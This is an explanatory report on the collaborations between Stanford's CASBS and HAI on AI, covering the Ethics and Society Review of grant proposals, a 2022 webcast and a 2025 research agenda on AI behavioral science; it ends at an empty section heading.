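# How CASBS has worked with Stanford HAI and other Stanford centers on AI

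## The centers and their first joint work, 2019 to 2021

The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS) is a research center at Stanford University that hosts social scientists as fellows, usually for an academic year. Since 2019 it has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) with other Stanford centers. The most prominent of these is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds and hosts AI research across the campus. In the early years CASBS also worked with the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which is Stanford's ethics center, and the Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub (EST Hub), a temporary university initiative that the director of CASBS helped to lead. These ties led to an ethics review for AI grants, public events, a research agenda on AI and behavior, and a summer course for social scientists. Some of this was joint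 work, while in other cases the only connection was a grant or one person who held two jobs.

### CASBS, HAI and the ethics center

The Ford Foundation paid to set up CASBS in 1954. The center focused on the social sciences and invited fellows for a year, whereas an older institute for advanced study, founded at Princeton in 1930, had permanent fellows. Margaret Levi, a political scientist who became CASBS's director in 2014, described its early decades in Social Science Space's *A Pioneering Behavioral Science Think Tank at the Crossroads* (2014). The founders had hoped that scholars would stimulate one another and write great books, and some did. Levi cited John Rawls and Albert Hirschman as examples. But she said the center soon became a "monastic, or hermetic, kind of place" that protected the individual scholar above all.

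Levi had twice turned down approaches about the directorship before she took it with a mandate for change. She wanted more teams working on a shared question and fewer people working alone. One reason was that few donors would pay for "mostly privileged academics" to take a year off from teaching. Another was that CASBS had merged with Stanford only in 2008, while Levi chaired its board, and the merger made the university's other departments and centers easier to work with. One of the first groups she planned was about the future of work, and its leaders included John Markoff, then a technology writer at the *New York Times*.

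CASBS continued to host a yearly class of fellows. The 2019–20 class had 37 scholars from 23 American institutions and seven international ones, according to Social Science Space's *CASBS Announces 2019-20 Fellows* (2019). A fellow spending the year writing about AI does not make AI a CASBS program. People who lead projects based at the center have separate titles. Stanford professors are "faculty fellows" and outsiders are "research affiliates."

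HAI is much younger and much larger than CASBS. It formally opened with a symposium on March 18, 2019, under the philosopher and former provost John Etchemendy and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Adams, in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, counted 200 participating faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools and about 55 research teams the institute already supported. In these years HAI supported research mainly through seed grants, modest sums to start new projects. Stanford HAI's *HAI 2020 Annual Report* (2021) lists seed grants of $1.2 million in 2018, $1.8 million in 2019 and $2.5 million in 2020. HAI also houses other groups, including the AI Index, which tracks progress in AI, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In 2026 it combined with Stanford Data Science under the HAI name.

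CASBS is not one of HAI's member labs. Stanford HAI's *Research Centers & Partners* lists the McCoy Center among its outside centers, but not CASBS. In 2019–20 HAI had joint fellows with the McCoy Center, the Center for International Security and Cooperation and several other Stanford units, but its roster for that year lists none with CASBS. A partner list can miss small ties, however, and HAI did support at least one CASBS project in this period.

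According to Fundit's *McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society*, the McCoy Center's history goes back to an undergraduate honors program that began in 1986 under a faculty committee that included the economist Kenneth Arrow. Rob Reich, a professor of political science like Levi, directed the center in 2020 and had been an associate director of HAI since its launch. The ethics center was therefore represented in HAI's leadership, unlike CASBS.

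The EST Hub came out of a university planning exercise that collected 2,808 ideas from students, staff, faculty and alumni. Stanford's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, announced "Ethics, Society & Technology" in 2018 as the first of three presidential initiatives, according to Stanford News' *Stanford president outlines initiatives emerging from long-range planning process*. A year later, the university's long-range plan grouped the Hub and HAI under the theme of bridging disciplines. The Hub's planners intended it to run for three to five years, after which existing centers would take over its activities. The McCoy Center is now home to the Ethics, Society, & Technology Initiatives.

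### Four kinds of link

With so many overlapping centers on one campus, it is easy to see collaboration everywhere. A link between CASBS and another center can mean any of the following:

- A jointly run program, in which people acting for both centers share the decisions about what the program does.
- Funding or sponsorship, in which one center pays toward work that another center or an outside person carries out.
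- A person with posts in both places.
- An event that merely takes place at CASBS, with another organization in charge of its content.

A single project can involve more than one of these kinds of link, but a weaker link is not evidence of a stronger one. Posts at both centers are the easiest to overinterpret, because people at Stanford often hold several titles. Markoff, for example, was affiliated with CASBS by 2019, and HAI named him to its first group of Distinguished Fellows, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The judge and legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became director of CASBS, chaired the CASBS board from 2016 to 2021 and sat on HAI's advisory council for part of that time. Levi is among HAI's faculty. All three could pass ideas and introductions between the centers, but their appointments didn't commit either center to fund or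 start anything.

### The problem as Stanford people put it

Stanford had plenty of ethicists and social scientists. But Debra Satz, a philosopher and the dean of the School of Humanities and Sciences, said in Stanford News' *Ethics, Society and Technology Hub embeds ethics in teaching and research* (2020) that they "haven't been well integrated" into teaching and research on technology. Reich said the world knew Stanford for innovation and disruption, and he wanted it also to be known for understanding what technology does to society. At HAI's launch, Tessier-Lavigne had already spoken of putting humanists and social scientists alongside the people who develop AI.

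HAI held a workshop called "Embedding the Human in AI Research" on October 18, 2019, seven months after it opened. The workshop brought together 15 Stanford faculty members and researchers from the social sciences, the humanities and computer science. Communication scholars Jeff Hancock, Angèle Christin and Gabriella Harari led it with Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science. They asked what "human-centered" should mean, and whether HAI could create a way to bring social scientists into projects while the research questions were still open.

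The participants had a recent survey of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who had counted 84 such statements worldwide, 88% of them from after 2016. Transparency, fairness and privacy were common themes, and sustainability was poorly represented. Since many principles already existed, the workshop focused on how to act on them, but the participants adopted no mechanism for doing so. Stanford HAI's *Embedding the Human in AI Research* (2019) records more worries than answers. New faculty members worried about how much time interdisciplinary work would take, though they were intrigued and pleased to be invited. Participants also objected that ethics in technology is "very individualized," while inequality and bias can be built into whole systems.

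HAI's account of the workshop does not mention CASBS as host, sponsor or organizer, and it identifies all four leaders by their Stanford professorships. Someone from CASBS may have attended, but the workshop was an HAI event. It is evidence that people around HAI saw the same gap as Satz did and had not yet found a way to close it.

### Levi and the EST Hub

CASBS became involved through its director, Levi. Stanford chose her and Reich, two political scientists who each already ran a center, to lead the EST Hub. The role fit Levi's effort at CASBS since 2014 to connect social science with other fields, including technology. She wanted the Hub to bring about "culture change," so that students and researchers would go on working differently after it had closed.

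As co-director, Levi had authority in the Hub, and this gave CASBS a central role in Stanford's work on technology ethics that HAI's partner list doesn't show. But the post seems to have been hers more than CASBS's. *Margaret Levi*, a short profile from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes her as the director of CASBS and a past co-director of the Hub, so she apparently left the Hub post while she was still directing CASBS.

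The Hub mostly gave out grants. By September 2020 it had funded six new or revised courses, on subjects from race in science and engineering to the ethics of urban data. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Past Collaborative Research & Projects* lists 11 grants for research and student projects in 2020–21 and four more for quick studies of the pandemic. Students received money for a digital magazine on technology and society, a documentary about AI and power, and a group concerned with existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently spoil its prospects. Hannah Mieczkowski, a doctoral student in communication, led a study of AI-mediated communication, meaning messages that software modifies or writes, such as suggested email replies. She and her colleagues suspected that such tools learn mainly from the language of better-off white men and then spread it at the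 expense of other ways of speaking. Hancock, who helped lead HAI's workshop, collaborated on that study and led another on "Zoom fatigue."

The Hub also worked directly with HAI. Together with the computer science department, they began adding ethics lessons to core programming courses under the name Embedded EthiCS. Stanford HAI's *About* lists the program as a milestone and credits it to HAI, the department and the McCoy Center. CASBS had at most an indirect connection to the program, through Levi's leadership of the Hub.

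Of the 36 awards the McCoy Center lists over three academic years, only two had a project leader from CASBS, and Levi was a leader of both. In 2020–21 she, Satz, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein and the bioethicist David Magnus received support for an ethics review of AI research, which became a condition of HAI's grants and the centers' most consequential joint project. The other award, in 2021–22, went to a program on humans, nature and machines. In the first case, at least, Levi was also co-leading the body that awarded the grant. This is common in university initiatives, whose heads are expected to start projects, but it means the grant cannot count as an outside judgment on CASBS's work.

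### Humans, Nature, and Machines

The second grant went to Humans, Nature, and Machines, a typical Hub-funded CASBS project. James Holland Jones, of Stanford's earth sciences school, led it with help from Levi and from Zachary Ugolnik, a program director at CASBS. The project started from the observation that many people study how humans relate to machines and many study how they relate to nature, but few study the two together. Its leaders thought climate change and automation made this separation hard to defend, since both would change which jobs exist and which of them the planet can sustain.

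They called for "an ethical partnership with nature, machines, and each other" in their grant proposal. Their more modest practical plan was to bring together behavioral and social scientists, evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers in a first phase, then run workshops and start and coordinate research projects. According to CASBS's *Humans, Nature, and Machines*, the program went on to help launch several projects, each with its own leaders and funding. It therefore convened researchers more than it did research itself, and any findings belong to the separate projects.

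AI was one of several strands of this work. The program also took up sustainability, which HAI, in its account of its 2019 workshop, described as poorly represented in AI ethics guidelines, but nothing indicates that the workshop prompted this. Of the four kinds of link, only funding applies, since the Hub gave a seed grant to a program that CASBS ran. HAI was neither a funder nor a partner.

The program's web page offers one AI resource, *Fluxus Landscape*. Şerife Wong, an artist in the San Francisco Bay Area who works on AI ethics, made it in partnership with CASBS and with support from HAI, according to CASBS's *AI Ethics & Governance Map Launches*. The support was presumably money, though CASBS gave no sum. Neither the program nor the Hub's grant produced the work. The launch notice is undated, but its account of Wong's career stops in 2019, which suggests a launch that year or in 2020,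 before the Hub made its grant to Humans, Nature, and Machines. Apart from the ethics review, this is the clearest early case of CASBS and HAI supporting the same work, though it was an artist's project and not a program the two centers ran together.

*Fluxus Landscape* is an interactive map of about 500 organizations and people concerned with AI ethics and governance. Wong built it on Kumu, a website for drawing networks, and revised it with comments from more than 20 people. It covers government task forces, company ethics teams, university centers, legislation and conferences, and its coverage of civil society is especially full, including worker movements and grassroots activists. Her rules for inclusion reflected her view of the field. She left out ordinary university courses on AI ethics, and companies that promote "AI for good" unless they also worked on the harms of AI. She included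 a few artists. Wong wanted users to notice where they would have drawn the boundary and whom they would have left out of the conversation about AI policy.

There is little sign that anyone has kept the map up to date. CASBS announced no schedule of revisions and left updates to users, under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy the map and alter the copy. Additions to a copy do not appear in the original, and CASBS's later program page still gives the figure of about 500. The map is best used as a picture of the field at the end of the 2010s. It predates many organizations that a newcomer would now look for first, including HAI's own Center for Research on Foundation Models, which opened in 2021.

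## An ethics review as a condition of AI grants, 2020 to 2026

The ethics review grew out of a rejected grant proposal that Satz and Bernstein had worked on together. Satz wrote in an email about the proposal that universities check research for risks to the people studied, but not for risks to society. Bernstein recalled in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that her comment "rattled around in my brain" until he had a plan to make researchers consider social risks before they could receive grant money. He took the idea to Levi, who had been working toward something similar in the social sciences, and they pitched it to HAI's leaders. HAI introduced them to Magnus, who had long experience of ethics review. Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and Satz became the chairs of what Stanford now calls the Ethics and Society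 Review (ESR).

Unlike most links between CASBS and HAI in these years, the ethics review was a jointly run program. HAI held the grant money, made the review a condition of receiving it and kept the final decision on every grant. CASBS coordinated the review and its evaluation through the EST Hub, which Levi helped lead. Levi called Betsy Rajala, the program director of CASBS, and Quinn Waeiss, a consultant to the center, the "key players" in that work.

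Besides the Hub and HAI, the review's early funders included the Public Interest Technology University Network, which gave a grant to create an ethics board for AI research, according to Stanford University's *Developing An Ethics Review Board for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). The National Science Foundation (NSF) later supported the work, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped fund its expansion.

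### What existing ethics review left out

Most American universities already had an Institutional Review Board (IRB), a committee that reviews research for risks to the people studied. Such committees have existed since the 1960s. The American boards work from the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, which was written in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which doctors left Black men untreated. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs them, the boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research." Many boards also won't review an AI project that has no human subjects in the legal sense, such as one that only tests an algorithm.

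Magnus gave the example of a project on wearable robotic devices. The researchers had thought carefully about the safety of people testing the devices in the laboratory, but not about the privacy problems that could arise once people wore them in daily life. The problem also occurred outside Stanford. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British study of ethics committees in the UK, Europe and the United States, lists AI projects that passed institutional review even though they claimed to identify homosexuality or criminality from images.

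Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explained in *ESR* why they thought other remedies were insufficient. Checklists and drop-in advice are voluntary, so they reach the researchers who already care about ethics. Some conferences ask authors to write about the ethics of their work, but by then the data and methods have been chosen and the study is finished. Grant applications come early in a project, and nearly all researchers need funding.

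### From risk statement to grant money

An applicant to HAI submits an ESR statement, usually about a page long, with the proposal. The statement covers risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. For each risk, the applicant must also name a principle that researchers in the field should follow to reduce it, and say how the project's design applies that principle. The chairs added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

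Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, a later set of instructions, gives the example of sensing technology that an employer or an authoritarian government might use for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control. To apply it, the researchers commit to a design that runs the algorithm on the user's device and keeps all the data there.

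HAI then judges the proposals on academic merit and sends the panel only the ones it would like to fund. Two faculty panelists read each of these, one from the proposal's broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The scores help the chairs decide which proposals the whole panel should discuss, and the researchers never see them. Members of the first panel came from nine fields, including anthropology, history, medicine and computer science.

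All applicants get anonymous comments from the two panelists, so that criticism doesn't sour relations between colleagues. If the panel has few concerns, it clears the project. Otherwise the researchers have to reply, and the chairs continue the discussion by email or in a meeting until the team makes commitments the panel finds adequate. This normally takes one to two weeks. The ESR then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the funds. If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's executive leadership decides, so the ESR can delay a grant or advise against it but cannot refuse one.

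### The first 41 proposals

The pilot began in spring 2020, when the process was still called the Ethics Review Board, and covered 41 proposals that HAI wanted to fund. Six were for Hoffman-Yee grants, HAI's large awards for teams, and 35 were for seed grants. According to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021), the panel cleared about 60% after written feedback, and the other 40% went through at least one round of revision. All six Hoffman-Yee proposals needed revision, compared with ten of the 35 seed grant proposals. The ESR recommended all 41, and HAI funded them.

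The panelists raised a risk that was missing from the researchers' statement on 26 of the 35 seed projects, 18 of which they cleared without asking for a revision. Researchers wrote most often about unrepresentative data or participants, while panelists most often raised harm to particular groups. Many applicants had trouble telling the new review from the IRB's. Fourteen of the 35 statements discussed matters that belong to the IRB, such as participants' consent.

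Sarah Billington, a professor of civil engineering, led one of the projects that had to revise. Her team wanted to design buildings that use sensors and machine learning to detect how occupants are doing and adapt. Privacy was already a large part of the research plan, but the panel asked whether an employer could use the system to watch individual workers, or to put productivity above everything else. Billington said the team had not thoroughly considered what future employers in such a building might do.

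The team explained its intentions and safeguards to the panel and began to consider new ways of aggregating and anonymizing the data. It also widened its research to ask how people do and don't want others to use information about them. The panel suggested that the researchers also speak up for privacy in their field, and Billington did so in her next talk. This is a good example of the process working as intended, though the team was receptive from the start. Billington said the review "deepened the conversations around privacy that we were already having." It led to the new research questions and the talk, but in June 2021 the team was still considering changes to how it handled data, so the example can't show whether the eventual system protected anyone better.

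### How good is the evidence?

To find out whether the review had worked, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received responses from 23 projects. Between December 2020 and February 2021, they also interviewed 16 researchers from 15 projects for 30 to 60 minutes each. In the survey, 58% of respondents, and 67% of those who had revised, said the ESR had influenced the design of their project. Every respondent was willing to go through the process again.

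These figures come from small samples. *Ethics and society review*, the version of the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%. The 67% is even less certain, because only ten seed projects had revised. The survey left out the six Hoffman-Yee teams, which had all been through the fuller process. As for the willingness to return, anyone who wanted another HAI grant would have had little choice. When Bernstein and colleagues asked about this, all the respondents who had revised said they would take part voluntarily, but 37% of the others would do it only if HAI required it.

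The interviews clarify what "influenced" meant. Four of the 16 researchers described a concrete change they had made, in one case to the project's guiding question. Six more were at an early stage and expected an effect later. The other six reported no change, in one case because the panel's concerns were about data the researcher had already collected.

All of this evidence comes from the researchers' own accounts. The Data Ethics Club, a British discussion group, read the paper in September 2021. In *ESR*, a summary of the meeting, Day (2021) objected that the study had measured how participants felt and not whether the process achieved its purpose. The designers would describe that purpose modestly. The instructions to applicants say the ESR should be "a coach, not a reviewer," and Levi said that "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher," who should have good reasons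 and a plan for reducing the harms they can. If the aim is to make researchers think earlier and harder, asking them whether they did is a reasonable way to start, but their answers cannot show that the research did less harm.

The study had no comparison group of similar projects that had skipped the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what the participants had thought about ethics beforehand. A few had applied to HAI because of the review. The designers called their analysis exploratory. Their count of newly raised risks is more reliable because it comes from the documents rather than from anyone's memory or goodwill, but it also does not show what the researchers did afterward.

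The paper's six authors, the four chairs plus Rajala and Waeiss, were evaluating their own program, so the study was not independent. They did address the most obvious conflicts of interest. The interviewers came from outside the ESR and HAI faculty, and Satz, who as dean had authority over some of the participants, did not analyze the data.

The most serious doubt about the review concerns its lack of rejections. Day noted that the power to say no had hardly mattered in practice, and pointed to a seed project on sensing stress at work. Its researchers had recognized that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, but their statement offered no principle or design feature to prevent this. When the panel asked for one, they wrote about protecting data but not about what should be done early on to address the risks of a commercial product. They finally promised to explain the privacy-preserving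 parts of their design in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this as appropriate to the level of risk.

The designers would rather improve a project than stop it, and they treat rejection as a last resort. By that standard, it isn't a failure that all 41 proposals got through, especially as HAI had already selected them. But a panel that accepted almost any promise would produce the same record. Bernstein and colleagues warned that too light a touch could turn the review into "ethicswashing," and they reported that at least one panelist had wanted to veto several projects. They also found that panelists tended to behave like ordinary reviewers, often raising new risks but much less often suggesting a specific way to reduce one.

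The researchers disagreed about giving the panel more power. Eleven interviewees thought it should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of them wanted revision to come first. Some engineers feared that worries about possible harm would stop people from studying important questions. A medical researcher doubted that the panel should have much authority if it faced no consequences when a project it had approved went wrong.

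The Data Ethics Club also objected that the people whom the technology might affect had no role in the decisions. Bernstein and colleagues agreed that bringing in community members was an obvious next step. The club's other objection was that researchers who disliked the review could look for a funder without one. The designers used the same fact to answer the charge that the ESR threatens academic freedom, since anyone can seek money elsewhere. Both the objection and the reply are right, so the review constrains least the researchers most determined to avoid it, at least until other funders adopt something like it.

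A review before the research starts will also miss problems that appear later. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended several stages of review for high-risk projects. The ESR's designers planned to ask grantees for short updates in their annual reports to HAI, which could at least show whether a team like the stress-sensing researchers had kept its promise.

### Later figures and the toxicity case

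The review continued after the pilot. In November 2024, the four chairs, Rajala, Waeiss and their colleague Raio Huang described their experience in a letter to the NSF, which had asked for advice on research ethics. In the letter, published by Stanford HAI (2024), they wrote that the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals for grants worth more than $67 million in total. That is a little more than 30 proposals a year over the five years they counted, so the review had not grown since the pilot.

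The ESR staff record which risks come up in each proposal and in the panelists' comments. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequity in 60%, loss of privacy in 45%, errors by the AI tool itself in 34%, the exclusion of affected communities in 26% and mistakes by users in 23%. These shares reflect researchers' and panelists' concerns, not how often harm occurred. The instructions may have raised some of them. After the first year, they included a list of common risks, among them unrepresentative data and misuse, and applicants are likely to start from that list.

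The list of examples in the instructions did help one team, which had proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. After reading it, the researchers realized that someone could use the tool to find harmful substances instead of avoiding them. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought this would not be enough because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users, and encouraged stronger measures. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate.

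The team voluntarily went back to the ESR for more help, which led the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is the strongest evidence for coaching among the cases the designers have published, because the prompt revealed a risk the team had overlooked, the panel did not settle for the first answer, and other projects could use the resulting guidance. But the designers chose which cases to publish. The ESR also informs the funder when it thinks a project's risks outweigh its benefits, according to the letter, which does not give the number of times this has happened.

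### From CASBS to the McCoy Center

The program later moved from CASBS to the McCoy Center. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* web page, which lists the panelists for 2021–22, names CASBS as the administrator, the EST Hub as the parent body and HAI as the partner. In January 2022, CASBS still described its part as "integral" in *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research*. In June 2023, The Stanford Daily credited the McCoy Center, CASBS and HAI with creating the ESR, and Rajala was still the program director at CASBS. By the time of the letter to the NSF, she was the ESR's program director at the McCoy Center, and all four chairs listed the ESR as part of that center.

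The move therefore probably took place between the middle of 2023 and November 2024. It fits the original plan for the EST Hub, which was to hand its activities to existing centers after a few years. The program that CASBS had helped start and run was now a partnership between HAI and the McCoy Center, though its chairs stayed the same and Rajala moved with it.

The founders had hoped the model would spread much further. In 2021 James Landay, an associate director of HAI, expected some version of it to "start to become the norm in AI development." *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, 2022) mentioned the model among recent developments in the field. Researchers at Stanford asked the panel for advice on projects outside the grant process, and Waeiss brought a mock review into a course on designing AI. In Stanford University's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation*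 (2023), the EST Hub wrote that several major technology companies were using the ESR as a model and that the European Commission's ethics service was learning about it. But the Hub was promoting its own work and did not name the companies, and an organization can learn from the ESR without making funding conditional on a review.

The number of proposals was a problem from the beginning. Magnus pointed out that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000, and faculty time is limited. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or junior scholars could sort the proposals first, so that faculty would have to review only about half. The NSF already asks applicants to describe how their work benefits society, so the 2024 letter to the agency suggested that it ask about harms in the same place and add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels. This would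 be easier to adopt than a separate board, but it would lose much of the back-and-forth that the Stanford researchers had valued.

HAI itself has kept the review for its seed grants. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* required a one-page ESR statement and both a scientific review and an ethics and society review of each proposal. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, with a deadline of August 18, 2026, kept these requirements for about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and named Rajala as the contact for questions about the statement. Both calls also list the ESR's recommendations among the criteria for selecting proposals, which is slightly at odds with the idea of the review as a coach. One engineer in the pilot had worried about this, fearing that HAI might end up adding a score for social good to the score for scientific merit, though neither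 call specifies how much the recommendations count.

It is less clear whether the larger Hoffman-Yee grants still require the review. In the pilot, the panel demanded revisions to every proposal for these grants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* asks applicants about "risks and payoffs" in their initial letter but does not mention the ESR. HAI set out the requirements for full proposals separately, so the omission doesn't mean that it dropped the review. In November 2026, HAI announced awards totaling $3.5 million to seven teams.

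## Public events and a research agenda on AI and behavior, up to 2025

The ethics review reached researchers only after they had planned a project and applied for funding. CASBS also promoted a more ambitious idea, that social scientists should help design AI systems from the start. It made that case in a 2022 public webcast that HAI co-sponsored. In spring 2025 it hosted a workshop that led to a research agenda for "AI behavioral science," but HAI's only visible link to the workshop was through participants.

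### The 2022 webcast

On June 14, 2022, CASBS held an hour-long webcast, "Building Social Science into the Foundation of AI Practice" (CASBS, 2022). Jacob Ward, an NBC News correspondent and former CASBS fellow, moderated a discussion among Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University; Jennifer Logg, a psychologist who studies how people respond to advice from algorithms; and Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who directs the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which works with government agencies on data and AI. CASBS also released the discussion as a podcast episode (Chartable, *Better AI Through Social Science*).

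The announcement, CASBS's *Building Social Science into the Foundation of AI Practice*, argued that machine learning can optimize whatever measure its developers choose, but can't determine which measure to use, how to assemble the data or how to handle ethical trade-offs. It also argued that the real goal is often a system of people working with an algorithm, and that designing one takes ideas from ethics, psychology, organizational design and behavioral economics.

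Jim Guszcza, a CASBS research affiliate and Deloitte's former US chief data scientist, was leading a project there on the same theme. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Jim Guszcza Looks at AI Through the Lens of Human Behavior*, he described a "first-mile problem" and a "last-mile problem." The first-mile problem is that developers have to design the right dataset rather than use whatever data is convenient, which he considered more a task for social science than for computer science. The last-mile problem is that an algorithm has to lead to a good outcome as well as produce an accurate output. A diagnostic algorithm, for example, succeeds only if the patient gets better, and that depends on what the doctor does with the output. Guszcza based his argument on 25 years as a data scientist, not on a comparison of projects with and without social scientists.

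CASBS listed six co-sponsors for the webcast: HAI, RegLab, the Rockefeller Foundation, the Behavioral Science & Policy Association, the Psychology of Technology Institute and Northwestern's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence. It did not say what any of them contributed. Ho was the event's link to RegLab, and Hammond was its link to Northwestern. Guszcza sits on the advisory board of the Psychology of Technology Institute, according to THE NEW INSTITUTE's *Jim Guszcza*.

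The only funding on record is from the Rockefeller Foundation. In *The Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University 2021* (2021), the foundation records a grant of $199,764 to help CASBS create a "field of AI practice" that would combine data science with the social sciences. The grant ran from April 2021 to August 2022, so it may well have supported the webcast, which the foundation did not mention. The foundation did sponsor Guszcza's project, which ended with a 2022 meeting at the foundation's center in Bellagio, Italy. The participants proposed a shared "design pattern language" to help people from different fields work together on AI. A CASBS white paper on "hybrid intelligence" followed in October 2022.

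CASBS's *Social Science for a World in Crisis* lists all 23 webcasts in the series, which ran from spring 2020 to spring 2023 with support from the Hewlett Foundation and individual donors. HAI co-sponsored only this one. The EST Hub co-sponsored a 2021 discussion called "High-tech Modernism," and the McCoy Center co-sponsored one on political economy in which Satz took part.

### The spring 2025 workshop

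By 2025, chatbots had become a new subject of study for social scientists. Matthew Jackson, Qiaozhu Mei, Yutong Xie, Stephanie Wang and Walter Yuan organized a one-day workshop on AI behavioral science at CASBS. Jackson, a Stanford economist known for his work on social networks, had been a CASBS fellow in 2005–06. Mei and Xie came from the University of Michigan, and Wang from the University of Pittsburgh. Yuan runs MobLab, a company Wang co-founded that provides economics experiments for classrooms.

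The program's four sessions covered AI as a research tool, behavioral science as a way to evaluate AI, what AI behavior can reveal about human decisions, and how people and AI might work together to benefit society. Three of the 13 scheduled speakers were from Stanford: the computer scientist Diyi Yang, the sociologist Robb Willer and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The other speakers included the behavioral economist Colin Camerer of Caltech and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg of Cornell.

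HAI was linked to the workshop through Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a part of HAI. But the organizers' program lists no sponsors, and nothing else indicates that HAI paid for the workshop or helped plan it. CASBS provided the venue, and some of the same people were later involved in AIMS, the CASBS summer course for social scientists.

The workshop's main product was *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025), which a Stanford project site lists as a working paper. Seventeen of its 19 authors were organizers or scheduled speakers at the workshop, and the other two were Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and Moshe Tennenholtz of the Technion. The four Stanford authors gave the university as their affiliation without mentioning HAI or CASBS, though a footnote credits the workshop at CASBS. The paper reports no new experiment. It divides a fast-growing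 field into three areas to help researchers coordinate.

### AI as a tool for studying people

One proposal is to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as stand-ins for human subjects. A researcher describes a person to the model and asks it to answer as that person would. According to Jackson and colleagues, an automated survey can take a day and cost a few hundred dollars, while a simulated interview takes seconds and costs pennies. Researchers could therefore test many versions of an experiment before paying to run the best ones on people. They could also simulate people who are hard to interview, such as political leaders or members of small minorities.

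The agenda relies here on work by Luke Hewitt, Willer and two colleagues, who collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' responses and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85 out of a maximum of 1, and accuracy remained high for unpublished experiments that the model could not have seen in training. This is strong evidence that a model can help researchers choose which experiments to run. But the correlation can be high even if every predicted effect is twice as large as the real one, and predicting an average response is easier than reproducing how people differ.

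Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that simulated subjects may not match the variation among real people, or how their characteristics correlate. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, found such a mismatch in a simple game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The best reply to 20 is therefore 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on, so a player's choice indicates how many steps ahead they are thinking. Nearly all the advanced methods the researchers tried, across many models, failed to reproduce the spread of human choices. Newer models may do better, but a researcher would have to check them against real people in each new setting, which takes away some of the savings.

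Jackson's own work uses models differently, to study motives. In *Network Science's Chief Economist*, a 2026 episode of the CASBS podcast Human Centered, he explained that his team looks for instructions that make a model play a game as a particular group of people did. If telling the model to be fair-minded reproduces one group's choices and telling it to be selfish reproduces another's, the instructions suggest what might have motivated each group.

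The economist Rajiv Sethi, who interviewed Jackson, pointed out that different motives can lead to the same behavior. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A player might offer half out of fairness, or out of fear that the other will reject anything less. An instruction that reproduces the offer therefore gives a possible motive, but not necessarily the real one. Sethi asked whether AI could infer motives from the data without this method, and Jackson said he didn't know.

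### Behavioral science as a way to study AI

Another proposal makes the AI the subject of study. Companies often keep a model's code and training data secret, and even open code is hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest judging a model by what it does. Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices, a method they call revealed preference. A researcher can likewise infer the goal that would best explain a model's choices and use it to predict what the model will do next. The model needn't really have that goal, as long as it behaves as if it does.

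The main example is a 2024 study by Mei, Xie, Yuan and Jackson. They gave versions of ChatGPT a personality questionnaire and a set of classic games, and compared the results with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of $100 to give to someone else. People vary widely, and some keep everything. Jackson said the chatbots typically gave half, and that when their behavior differed from people's, it tended to be more generous. The chatbots also tended to accept a wider range of offers in the ultimatum game.

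Jackson and colleagues also want to use social science to improve AI. Game theory has already contributed a training method, regret minimization, in which a system learns from how much better it would have done with other choices. They suggest regulators could also use behavioral tests, since companies have goals other than the public's welfare. They expect a model's biases to be easier to correct than a person's, because developers can change its training or its instructions.

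But a model that is easy to change is also hard to characterize. According to the agenda, wording, language and framing can significantly alter a model's answers. Jackson said in the podcast that a model made a different choice when his team told it in advance that it would have to explain its choice. He also called findings about particular models "somewhat ephemeral" because new versions keep replacing the ones his team tested, though he thought the method would last longer than the results.

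### How people and AI affect each other

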